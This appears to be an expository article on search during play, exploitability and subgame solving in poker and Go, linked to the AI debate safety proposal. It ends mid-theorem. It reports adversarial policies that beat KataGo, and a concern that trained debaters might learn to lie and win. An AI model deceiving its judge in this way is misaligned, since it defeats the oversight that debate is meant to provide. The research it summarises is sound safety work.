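# Test-time search and subgame solving as routes to near-equilibrium play, in large games and in AI debate

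## Games, equilibria, and strategies computed before play

Test-time search, also called decision-time search, is computation that a game-playing program does during play to improve its next move. The strongest programs for chess, Go and poker combine it with a strategy computed or trained beforehand. In games with hidden information, such as poker, the search usually takes the form of subgame solving, in which the program computes a new strategy for the rest of the game and plays it in place of the old one. Researchers judge the result by how close it comes to an equilibrium, meaning play that even a perfect opponent cannot exploit. Equilibrium also matters to an AI safety proposal called debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, because debate is a game and the case for it depends on both systems playing it well.

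### Games and equilibria

An extensive-form game is a tree of possible events. At each branching point, either a player acts or a chance event occurs, such as a card deal or die roll, and each leaf gives every player a payoff. Poker players, unlike chess or Go players, cannot see everything that has happened. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard way to model this, in which the states a player cannot tell apart form one information set and the player must choose each action with the same probability in all of them.

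In Texas hold'em, for example, each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear face up between rounds of betting. When a player first sees her two cards, her opponent could hold any of 1,225 hands, and those 1,225 states form one information set. A public state is wider and covers every position consistent with what both players have seen. In poker, it fixes the bets and the shared cards but leaves both private hands open.

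A strategy assigns a probability to each available action at each of a player's information sets. It covers the whole game, including situations that may never come up. Probabilities matter because a predictable player reveals information. If a poker player bets only with good cards, for example, opponents soon learn to fold to those bets.

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins exactly what the other loses. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Such a game can have many equilibria, but they all have the same expected payoff, called the game value. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy gets at least that value on average against any opponent.

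The best response to a strategy is whatever strategy earns the most against it. Exploitability uses the best response as a measuring stick. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, write the exploitability of player *i*'s strategy σᵢ as

exp(σᵢ) = uᵢ(σ\*) − uᵢ(σᵢ, BR(σᵢ))

where uᵢ is player *i*'s expected payoff, σ\* is an equilibrium and BR(σᵢ) is the opponent's best response to σᵢ. The first term is the game value and the second is what the player gets in the worst case.

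In a game of rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 1, one player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The opponent's best response is to throw paper every round, which wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25. The game value is 0 and the biased player averages −0.25 against this response, so the biased player's exploitability is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25 per round. Exploitability is 1, the maximum, for a player who always throws rock, and 0 for one who throws each with probability one third.

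### Winning against being hard to exploit

Against an opponent who always throws scissors, the biased player wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so she gains 0.25 per round on average, while an equilibrium player would only break even. In a tournament full of scissors-throwers, the exploitable strategy would rank first.

Results between programs can also be cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, argue that such cycles make head-to-head comparisons hard to interpret in games with hidden information. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about fixed opponents, since testing against them can reward brittle agents that exploit one opponent's quirks and can be exploited themselves. The reverse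 inference, from low exploitability to winning, is safer. Rudolph and colleagues observe that in complex games a program with low exploitability tends to win reliably in practice, probably because ordinary opponents make mistakes that lower their payoff even against an equilibrium strategy.

The top three programs at the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition won or lost less than 0.024 big blinds per hand against one another (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested the second- and third-placed programs and two older ones against a purpose-built adversary. Their method, local best response, has access to the program's action probabilities. After each action, it uses Bayes' rule to update the odds of every hand the program might hold, then picks the action that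 would earn the most if nobody bet again. This strategy is crude but legal, so its winnings are a lower bound on what a perfect opponent would win.

The adversary won more than three big blinds per hand from all four programs. A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75, so these programs, among the best then available, would have lost less to a worst-case opponent by always folding. Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition, but the adversary's best result was about 4.0 big blinds per hand against Slumbot and 3.3 against Act1. Both figures are lower bounds on what a worst-case opponent could win, so Act1 could still be the more exploitable of the two.

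There is a comparable case in Go, where both players see the whole board. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries that beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, in more than 97% of games. The adversaries won by getting KataGo to make serious blunders, not by playing Go well.

Exploitability is the better measure, but it is often impractical to compute. Finding an exact best response traditionally means going through the entire game tree, which is feasible only for small games or games with a convenient structure. Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that calculate exploitability exactly in 30 to 90 seconds for five games with roughly 6 to 27 million information sets each. In one of these games, a version of liar's dice, all the chance events happen at the start and every later action is public, so the program can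 compute payoffs one public state at a time without separately tracing every combination of hidden dice. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) instead introduces long games that are hard to explore but designed to have a fast analytic formula for exploitability.

No such shortcut exists for full no-limit poker. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) proposes training a second agent by reinforcement learning to act as the best response, but this again yields only a lower bound, since a better-trained attacker might win more. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still reports exact exploitability only for mid-sized games that fit in memory and uses head-to-head play for the large ones.

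### Computing a strategy in advance

The standard method for computing an equilibrium in poker is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2007 in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. Two copies of a program play each other repeatedly. At every information set, the program keeps a running total of each action's regret, which is how much better it would have done by always taking that action there. In the next round it picks actions with probability proportional to their positive regret, so actions that would have done better become more likely. It weights each update by the probability that the opponent and chance would bring about that situation if the player were steering towards it, which is why the regret is called "counterfactual". The strategy can change sharply between rounds, but its average over all rounds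 converges towards an equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that once both players' average regret is below some small number ε, their average strategies form an equilibrium to within 2ε.

CFR has to store numbers for every action at every information set, so whether it can run depends on the size of the game. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counted the information sets in two-player Texas hold'em. The limit version, which fixes the size of every bet, has 3.19 × 10¹⁴, or 1.38 × 10¹³ after merging deals that are strategically identical, such as those that differ only by swapping suits. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, ran an improved version of CFR on 4,800 processors for 68 days and essentially solved the game, meaning that they got the strategy's exploitability below a thousandth of a big blind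 per hand. Bowling and colleagues calculate that a perfect opponent could play 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for 70 years and still not show with 95% confidence that the strategy was imperfect.

No-limit hold'em lets players bet any whole number of their remaining chips, and this alone makes it far larger than limit hold'em. In the competition version, where each player starts with 20,000 chips, Johanson counted about 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹ information sets. Standard CFR would need 523 terabytes of memory for the limit game. For this no-limit game, it would need about 10¹³⁸ yottabytes (a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes), which is more than any foreseeable computer could have.

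Researchers therefore solve a smaller game instead. Abstraction merges similar situations so that the program learns one strategy for all of them. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, by Brown and Sandholm, describes the abstraction behind Libratus, which beat four top professionals with the help of search during play. The program can consider a limited set of bet sizes and round the rest, because a bet of $101 is much like a bet of $100. It also groups similar hands into buckets, so a king-high flush might be grouped with a queen-high flush. For the last betting round, Brown and Sandholm sorted 2.4 billion possible hands into 1.25 million buckets, or about 1,900 hands per bucket. Solving the smaller game produces a blueprint, which is an approximate strategy for the whole game, computed before play begins.

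Each merger loses some detail of the full game, and the effect does not show up inside the smaller game. Opponents who kept to the same abstraction could win only about two thousandths of a bet per hand from the strategy that Zinkevich and colleagues computed in 2007. The researchers pointed out that this figure does not apply to other opponents. Lisý and Bowling later measured the difference for a program that distinguished every hand but considered only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. A best response confined to those actions would win 0.09 big blinds per hand from it, while local best response with a wider choice of bets won 2.4. When Lisý and Bowling restricted local best response to the program's own four actions, it lost about half a big blind per hand, even though a winning reply existed, so a program that does not lose to local best response may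 still be exploitable.

Subgame solving can start from any strategy for the full game, as Brown and Sandholm note, so the blueprint can come from a neural network trained by self-play instead of from CFR. Across some 7,000 training runs, Rudolph and colleagues found that general-purpose policy gradient methods, which adjust a network to favour actions that earned more, matched or beat algorithms built on classical game theory, including CFR. The methods that did well also limit how far each update moves the strategy and keep it somewhat random. These results contrast with plain self-play's poor reputation in games with hidden information, where each side's best reply keeps shifting and the two strategies can cycle. Rudolph and colleagues are cautious about generalising, because they tested five games, four of them rather similar.

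### Debate as a game

Debate would depend on training of this general kind. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for questions too hard for a person to answer or check directly. Two AI debaters each answer a question, possibly in the same way, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. Each debater is trained to win, and one wins when the other loses, so the game is zero-sum.

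Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only one path through the full tree of considerations, and that path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters choose the strongest available reply at each step. Irving and colleagues formalize this with a judge limited to a modest (polynomial) amount of computation. Such a judge can settle problems in the class NP by checking a single proposed answer. With optimal debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger, which includes perfect play in board games of limited length.

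The hope for honest debate rests on one empirical claim, that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this holds, both debaters should be honest at equilibrium. But Irving and colleagues concede that no practical system will play optimally, and that their hope for honest behaviour near the equilibrium is "far from a solid argument." They also describe how training might cycle. Both debaters could become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then one could go back to lying and win for a while.

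Later work has separated the existence of a good equilibrium from the task of reaching it. The original theory could require the honest debater to simulate an exponentially long computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially many. This helps show that a good equilibrium exists, but training must still find it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe their evidence that training could do so in realistic time as weak, because it comes from games small enough to write out as a table, and debate is too large for that.

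A poker program with a rough blueprint is in a similar position, and search during play can make up for some of the blueprint's weaknesses. Irving and colleagues mention in passing that debaters could simulate debates at test time to strengthen their answers, and the players in their one machine experiment relied on search with no training. Two players argued over which digit a handwritten image showed, revealing six pixels between them to an image classifier that acted as judge. Before each move, they simulated 10,000 continuations and used the classifier to judge how each would end. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, whereas the correct digit won 88.9% of debates. A human judge could not rule on 10,000 simulated debates before every statement, so debaters searching in ordinary language would have to predict the verdicts.

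## AlphaZero-style search in games where everything is visible

Search during play is simplest in games without hidden information, such as chess and Go. The best move depends only on the current position, not on how the players reached it or what they would have done elsewhere. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, describe each new position as the start of a subgame that a program can analyse on its own. Poker lacks this property, because the right way to bet a strong hand depends on how the player would bet weak ones.

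### Solving one position at a time

If a game is small enough, a program can solve a position by backward induction. It starts from the final positions, where the rules fix the result, and works back one move at a time. Under the minimax rule, a position gets the highest value among the positions that can follow it if the player is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is to move.

Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black can choose between a reply that loses (+1 for White) and one that wins (−1 for White). After the second, every reply leads to a draw (0). Black would choose the winning reply to the first move, so that move is worth −1 to White. The second is worth 0, so White should play it. Choosing the minimax move in every position is an equilibrium strategy, and it needs no randomness because neither player has private information to conceal.

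Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so no program can work back from the end of the game. Programs instead look a limited number of moves ahead and then apply a leaf evaluation, which estimates how the game will end from there. Alan Turing and David Champernowne designed a chess program that worked this way in 1948, with an evaluation formula written by hand. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, used the same basic method. Later chess programs such as Stockfish also used it, with alpha-beta pruning to skip branches that provably cannot change the result.

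Minimax still carries a guarantee when it uses a leaf evaluation that is never wrong by more than some amount δ. The value it gives each available move is then also wrong by at most δ, so the move it picks is at most 2δ worse than the best one. The guarantee depends on the largest error among the positions searched, so a small average error is not enough. If an evaluation is excellent on most positions but badly wrong on a few, an opponent who can steer the game towards those few can still win.

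### AlphaZero's tree search

In 2017, DeepMind replaced the handwritten evaluation with a neural network. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

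The network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move, along with an estimate of the final result from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The move probabilities are already a complete strategy, so they serve as a blueprint. Search then improves on them at the current position.

The method is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of future positions over many short simulations. For each move *a* from a position in the tree, the program stores three numbers: the network's probability P(*a*), the number of visits N(*a*), and Q(*a*), the average of all evaluations that simulations have returned after that move. Each simulation starts from the current position and walks down the tree. At every step it takes the move with the highest score under a rule known as PUCT, which Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, write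 as

score(*a*) = Q(*a*) + c · P(*a*) · √N / (1 + N(*a*))

where N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that the network considers likely and that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as a move collects visits.

When the walk reaches a position not yet in the tree, the program adds it and runs the network on it once. The network's probabilities become the P values for the moves from there. The program then passes the network's value back up the path, adding one visit to each move and updating its average. It flips the sign at each level, since what is good for one player is bad for the other. Older versions of the method also played games out to the end with quick, partly random moves, which explains the name "Monte Carlo". AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero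 use only the network's value.

Suppose a position has three moves, A, B and C, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In this example, c is 1 and an untried move has an average of 0. The table shows the scores before each simulation and the value that the simulation returns.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
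| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.1 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | +0.4 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.17 | B | |

All the scores start at 0, and here the program breaks the tie by choosing the most likely move, A. Before the second simulation, A's score is 0.1 + 0.6 × √1/2 = 0.40, so the program tries A again, this time continuing to the opponent's most likely reply. The new position is bad for the player, so A's average falls to −0.2 and its score to −0.2 + 0.6 × √2/3 = 0.08. B now has the highest score, and it still does after its first simulation gives a good result.

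When time runs out, the program plays each move *a* with a probability proportional to N(*a*)^(1/τ), where N(*a*) is the move's visit count and τ is a setting called the temperature. If three moves have 700, 80 and 20 visits, the program plays the first with a probability of 87.5% at a temperature of 1 and 98.6% at a temperature of 0.5. Visit counts are a steadier guide than average evaluations, because a single lucky evaluation can give a move a high average, but the move collects hundreds of visits only if its average stays high.

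### Search as policy improvement

In reinforcement learning, a strategy is usually called a policy. Silver and colleagues describe tree search as a policy improvement operator because it takes in the network's move probabilities and usually returns much stronger ones. They measured the difference on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. If the Elo formula held over a gap this wide, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search.

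KataGo, which has the same basic design, shows a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues estimated that the strongest KataGo network of 2022 played like a weak professional without search. It became superhuman at around 128 visits per move, and at 512 visits it was more than 600 Elo points above the best human player. These estimates are approximate because they chain together results between several programs. Across KataGo's networks, each doubling of visits raised the rating by roughly the same amount.

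A good network also reduces the number of positions that search needs to examine. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, and lost none of its 100 games against the 2016 version of Stockfish. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), all strong chess and shogi programs before AlphaZero relied on alpha-beta search with handwritten knowledge of the game.

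Training makes the gain from search permanent. AlphaGo Zero plays both sides of a game and searches before every move. For each position it stores the search probabilities π and the eventual result *z*. It then adjusts the network's weights θ so that the network's own probabilities *p* and value *v* come closer to these, by reducing the loss

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + k‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value towards the actual result, the second pulls the move probabilities towards those that search produced, and the third keeps the weights small. The next round of search starts from the improved network, which produces better games to learn from. AlphaGo Zero's first training run used 4.9 million games over about three days, with 1,600 simulations per move. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0.

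DeepMind's engineers had designed the PUCT rule by hand, and Grill and colleagues worked out what it computes. They proved that the visit counts approximate the move probabilities *y* that maximise

Σ *y*(*a*) Q(*a*) − λ · KL(P, *y*)

The first part is the search's estimate of the average result from *y*. The second is a penalty for moving away from the network's probabilities P, with the distance measured by KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The weight of the penalty is λ = c√N / (M + N), where M is the number of legal moves, and it shrinks roughly as 1/√N. The solution therefore stays close to P after a few simulations and depends almost entirely on what the search found after many. The same kind of restraint limits the size of each update in the policy gradient methods that Rudolph and colleagues tested. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026)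 describes the exact solution as the set of probabilities at which every move has the same PUCT-style score.

In the three-move example, the averages after three simulations are −0.2 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, and λ is about 0.29. The exact solution puts 71% on B and 24% on A, even though A has two visits and B has one. If the averages stayed the same for 800 simulations, λ would fall to 0.035 and the exact solution would put 96% on B.

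The example shows why visit counts work poorly with little search: they take time to reflect a discovery. Grill and colleagues tested this with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that also learns the rules of its environment. They replaced the visit counts with the exact solution and trained both versions on the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The modified version did much better with 5 simulations per move and only slightly better with 50.

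The proof takes the averages Q as given, and these come from the network's own evaluations. Search therefore improves the policy as judged by those evaluations. If they are badly wrong about some part of the game, search can make the policy's actual play worse.

### Does search make a program harder to exploit?

Gains in Elo do not show that search lowers exploitability, and exploitability is a coarse measure in Go and chess. *Approximate exploitability* points out that a strong chess program that loses to one line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. It is more informative to measure how much training an adversary needs to find a winning line, and how often it then wins.

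*Approximate exploitability* (2020) reports tests of this kind on a copy of AlphaZero. In Go, the trained adversary learned a highly effective exploit however many simulations AlphaZero used, but learning it took much longer when AlphaZero searched more. According to Wang and colleagues, the adversary won 90% of games against the network without search and 65% when it used 800 simulations per move. But the exploit depended on a technicality of computer scoring. Human players would have removed the adversary's effectively captured stones at the end of the game, and AlphaZero would have won.

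In chess, the adversary beat AlphaZero only early in AlphaZero's training. Its failure against later versions is weak evidence that they were robust. The researchers believe it failed because it never won a game by chance and so had nothing to learn from.

Wang and colleagues found two attacks on KataGo, and search affected them very differently. One gets KataGo to pass too early, which ends the game while KataGo is behind under computer scoring rules. The adversary won nearly every game when KataGo did not search, but only 15% of games when KataGo used 8 visits per move. An adversary that simulated KataGo's search exactly still won 88% of games at 8 visits, but 8% at 16. At 32 or more visits, the attack did not work at all.

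In the other attack, called the cyclic attack, the adversary lures KataGo into building a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. This attack also won every game against KataGo without search, and it still won most games when KataGo's search budget was far above the level needed for superhuman play. KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against the updated networks and against their own version, which had gone through nine rounds of attack and defence. The adversaries in the table all used only 600 visits per move.

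| Program attacked | Adversary's win rate, less search | Adversary's win rate, more search | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% at 4,096 visits | 56% at 65,536 | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine-round version, final adversary | 59% at 4,096 visits | 42% at 65,536 | Tseng and colleagues |
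| Nine-round version, separately trained adversary | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 | Tseng and colleagues |

More search helped in every case, but usually slowly. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The fall from 97% to 72% is worth about 460 Elo points, for 2,400 times as much search. Wang and colleagues estimate that an older KataGo network gains about 830 points against ordinary opponents from only 50 times as much search. Tseng and colleagues propose a similar test of robustness, which compares how quickly extra search raises a program's win rate against an adversary with how quickly it raises the win rate against a copy of the program with a fixed search budget. None of their defended programs did well on this test against the strongest adversaries, although some did against weaker ones. These figures all describe networks from 2022 to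 2024, and later ones may behave differently.

Even the slow decline may overstate how much search protects KataGo. The adversary predicts KataGo's replies from the network alone, and these predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. When Wang and colleagues gave an earlier version of the adversary an exact simulation of KataGo's search, it won all its games at the search budgets they had enough compute to test.

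Wang and colleagues tested directly whether more search improves KataGo's choice of moves. They took ten games it had lost and had a Go expert find the last position in each from which it could still have won. KataGo had played the wrong move in all ten positions with 1,600 visits. It ranked a winning move first in two of them with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000. So more search corrects many of these blunders with a feasible amount of compute.

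Adversaries can adapt to more search, though. An adversary trained against KataGo with more search set traps that took longer to close. On average, the capture came 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to avoid it, compared with 6.4 for an adversary trained against less search. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, and gave it a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five. This shows that such positions exist and that an adversary can reach them, but not how common they are, because all five came from lost games.

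### How search can amplify an evaluation error

Search chooses moves that lead to high evaluations. A position can have a high evaluation because it is good or because the network overrates it, and comparing many positions makes the second more likely. Suppose a player has 100 moves that all lead to even positions, worth exactly 0, and the network's evaluations have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 100 evaluations will be about +0.25 on average, and a program that looks one move ahead will choose the corresponding move even though it gives no advantage. The same error can occur when a debater writes many drafts and submits the one that a learned judge scores highest.

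Searching deeper usually reduces the effect of the network's error about a position. If its errors about later positions are unrelated to that first error, further simulations will bring the average closer to the true value. Averaging has this advantage over minimax, which can pass a single overestimate all the way up the tree.

Averaging does not help when the network makes the same mistake about every position along a line of play. In games that KataGo lost to the cyclic attack, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowered this estimate only one move before the capture. Until a simulation reaches the capture, the network gives each new position the same wrong value. The average stays high, so PUCT sends more simulations down the same line, and the visit counts increasingly favour the losing move.

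PUCT can also be very slow to examine the move that would reveal the mistake. Suppose the network gives the opponent's best reply a probability of 0.1%, and the reply at first looks 0.2 worse than the leading alternative. With c set to 1, the search first tries this reply after about 40,000 visits to the position, and tries it for the tenth time after about 4 million. If the refutation only becomes clear several moves later, ten visits may not be enough to find it.

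*Approximate exploitability* describes a real case where both problems occurred together. AlphaZero's network gave passing a very low probability, so passing did not appear in the search tree until the very end of the game. Once it appeared, the network evaluated it as a certain win, although it would lose. In one instance, further search lowered the estimate from 1.0 to 0.23, but by then the pass had so many visits that AlphaZero played it anyway.

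Self-play training may not remove such errors, because both players use the same network. If the network overrates a type of position, neither player has a reason to look for the moves that exploit the error, so the training games contain few examples of it leading to a loss. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the cyclic weakness. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer to test whether KataGo's convolutional network was the cause, and an adversary beat the new program in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The training loss also gives little weight to rare mistakes, because it averages the squared error over positions from self-play. The minimax guarantee would require a limit on the largest error in any position that an opponent could bring about.

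## Why hidden information breaks local search, and the construction that repairs it

KataGo's blunders came from wrong evaluations, so a program that could search every line to the end of the game would avoid them. Hidden information causes a separate problem that remains even when the rest of the game is small enough to solve exactly. The best strategy for the rest of the game can depend on payoffs in branches the players can no longer reach. Brown and Sandholm demonstrate this with a small game called Coin Toss.

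### Coin Toss

A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only Player 1 sees the result. She then either sells the coin or plays. Selling earns her $0.50 on average if the coin landed heads and costs her $0.50 if it landed tails. If she plays, Player 2 can either guess how the coin landed or forfeit. A correct guess costs Player 1 $1, while a wrong guess or a forfeit earns her $1. Player 2 should never forfeit, but the option matters later. The game is zero-sum.

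The Play subgame begins once Player 1 decides to play, and its only decision is Player 2's guess. If he always guesses heads, Player 1 sells when the coin lands heads and plays when it lands tails, for an average of (0.50 + 1)/2 = $0.75. If he always guesses tails, she plays on heads and sells on tails, for an average of (1 − 0.50)/2 = $0.25. If he guesses heads half the time and tails half the time, she also averages $0.25.

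Player 2 does best by guessing heads a quarter of the time and tails three quarters of the time. Player 1 then averages $0.50 from playing with heads and −$0.50 from playing with tails, the same as she would get by selling, so her overall average is $0 whatever she does. Player 2 cannot push that average lower, because she can guarantee it by always selling. The value of the game is therefore $0.

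Now suppose only the sale prices change, so that selling costs $0.50 with heads and earns $0.50 with tails. Player 2 should now guess heads three quarters of the time and tails one quarter. The Play subgame has the same moves, payoffs and hidden information as before, but its solution has reversed, so Player 2 cannot find the right probabilities by analyzing that subgame alone.

The solution reverses because Player 2's guess also affects which coins Player 1 is willing to play. For each coin, Player 2 has to make playing no better for Player 1 than selling it.

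### Solving on the assumption that the opponent followed the blueprint

One way to supply the missing information, called unsafe subgame solving, is to assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. The program uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each hidden position is, then solves the subgame as though chance had dealt the positions with those probabilities.

Brown and Sandholm apply it to a deliberately poor blueprint, in which Player 1 plays three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. Player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits a quarter of the time. If Player 1 has followed this blueprint, a coin that she plays is heads with probability 0.6. Guessing heads wins Player 2 an average of $0.60 − $0.40 = $0.20, guessing tails loses him an average of $0.20, and forfeiting loses him $1, so the solution is to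 guess heads every time.

Against the blueprint, Player 1's best response is to sell heads for $0.50 and play tails, which also earns her $0.50 on average. If Player 2 always guesses heads, she still sells heads for $0.50 but earns $1 by playing tails, so her best-response value rises from $0.50 to $0.75. Because the game value is 0, these two values are also Player 2's exploitability. Unsafe solving therefore made his strategy easier to exploit, even though it removed his worst action, forfeiting.

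A better blueprint would not remove the danger. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors in which Player 1 chooses first, in secret, and Player 2 then replies. At equilibrium, Player 1 chooses each option a third of the time. If Player 2 assumes this strategy is fixed, every reply earns 0 on average, so "always play rock" counts as a solution to his part of the game, even though it loses every round to an opponent who switches to paper.

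*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) explains the failure by listing the value to Player 1 of each of her hidden choices. At equilibrium, rock, paper and scissors are all worth 0. If Player 2 always plays rock, they are worth 0, 1 and −1. The average is still 0 if she chooses each a third of the time, so the solver rates always playing rock as highly as the equilibrium strategy. Unsafe solving minimises this average, but Player 1 controls the weights and can put them all on paper.

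Burch and colleagues measured the effect in Leduc hold'em, a toy version of poker with six cards and two betting rounds. They computed an almost exact equilibrium, threw away its strategy for the second round and re-solved that round during play. With unsafe solving, exploitability levelled off at about 0.08 chips per hand, however long the solver ran. Ganzfried and Sandholm also show in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* that solving the end of a game separately can produce highly exploitable strategies in some games.

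Unsafe solving still often works well. Brown and Sandholm tested it in flop hold'em, a shortened no-limit game with two betting rounds, using blueprints that grouped second-round hands into buckets. With 200 buckets, unsafe solving lowered exploitability from 284 to 66 thousandths of a big blind per hand, but with 30,000 buckets it raised exploitability from 41 to 397. In a smaller version of the game, also with 30,000 buckets, it lowered exploitability from 9.1 to 0.6.

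*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) found that, in three small games, unsafe solving does well with poor blueprints and gets worse as the blueprint improves. Coin Toss suggests a reason. If Player 1 follows an equilibrium strategy and sometimes plays, a coin that she plays is equally likely to be heads or tails. If Player 2 estimates the probability of heads at slightly above one half, the solution is to guess heads every time, and if slightly below, tails every time. The correct mix is a solution only when the estimate is exactly one half, and then so is every other mix.

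### Building the resolving gadget

Burch and colleagues repair local search by dropping the assumption about how the opponent has played. The program builds a slightly larger game, called the resolving gadget, in which the opponent gets an extra choice just before the subgame begins. Player 2 would build it for Coin Toss as follows.

1. **Find the starting positions.** If either player cannot tell two positions apart, the subgame must contain both or neither. Here there are two, heads and tails, each with Player 1 having chosen to play.
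2. **Weight them without using the opponent's choices.** Each position's weight is the probability that chance and the re-solving player's own moves would lead there if the opponent were trying to reach it. Player 2 has not yet moved, so only the coin flip counts. The weights are one half each, instead of the 0.6 and 0.4 that unsafe solving used.
3. **Compute the alternative payoffs.** For each information set that the opponent could be in at the start, this is the value of her best response to the blueprint from there on. With heads, the blueprint's guesses give her −1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 0. With tails, they give her 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.
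4. **Add the choice and solve.** Before each starting position, the opponent either takes the alternative payoff, which ends the game, or enters the subgame. The program solves this whole game with CFR or any other equilibrium-finding method. It then uses the re-solving player's half of the solution and discards the opponent's half.

With the added choice, Player 2 can no longer make up for doing badly when the coin lands one way by doing well when it lands the other. If he always guesses heads, Player 1 takes the alternative payoff of $0 with heads and enters the subgame with tails to win $1, for an average of $0.50. Under the blueprint, she could average at most (0 + 0.50)/2 = $0.25, so always guessing heads does not solve the gadget.

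Player 2 guesses heads with probability *h* and tails with probability *t*. Player 1's expected payoff from entering is 1 − 2*h* with heads and 1 − 2*t* with tails. To keep these payoffs from exceeding 0 and 1/2 respectively, Player 2 needs *h* to be at least 1/2 and *t* to be at least 1/4. Any strategy that meets both conditions solves the gadget.

| Player 2's strategy | Player 1 earns by playing heads | Player 1 earns by playing tails | Exploitability in the full game | Solves the gadget? |
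|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint: heads 1/2, tails 1/4, forfeit 1/4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Unsafe solution: always heads | −1 | 1 | 0.75 | No |
| Heads 3/4, tails 1/4 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Heads 1/2, tails 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Equilibrium: heads 1/4, tails 3/4 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | No |

### Why exploitability cannot rise

Let σ be Player 2's blueprint. Let σ′ be the strategy that follows the gadget's solution inside the subgame and the blueprint everywhere else. The theorem states that

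exp(σ′) ≤ exp(σ)

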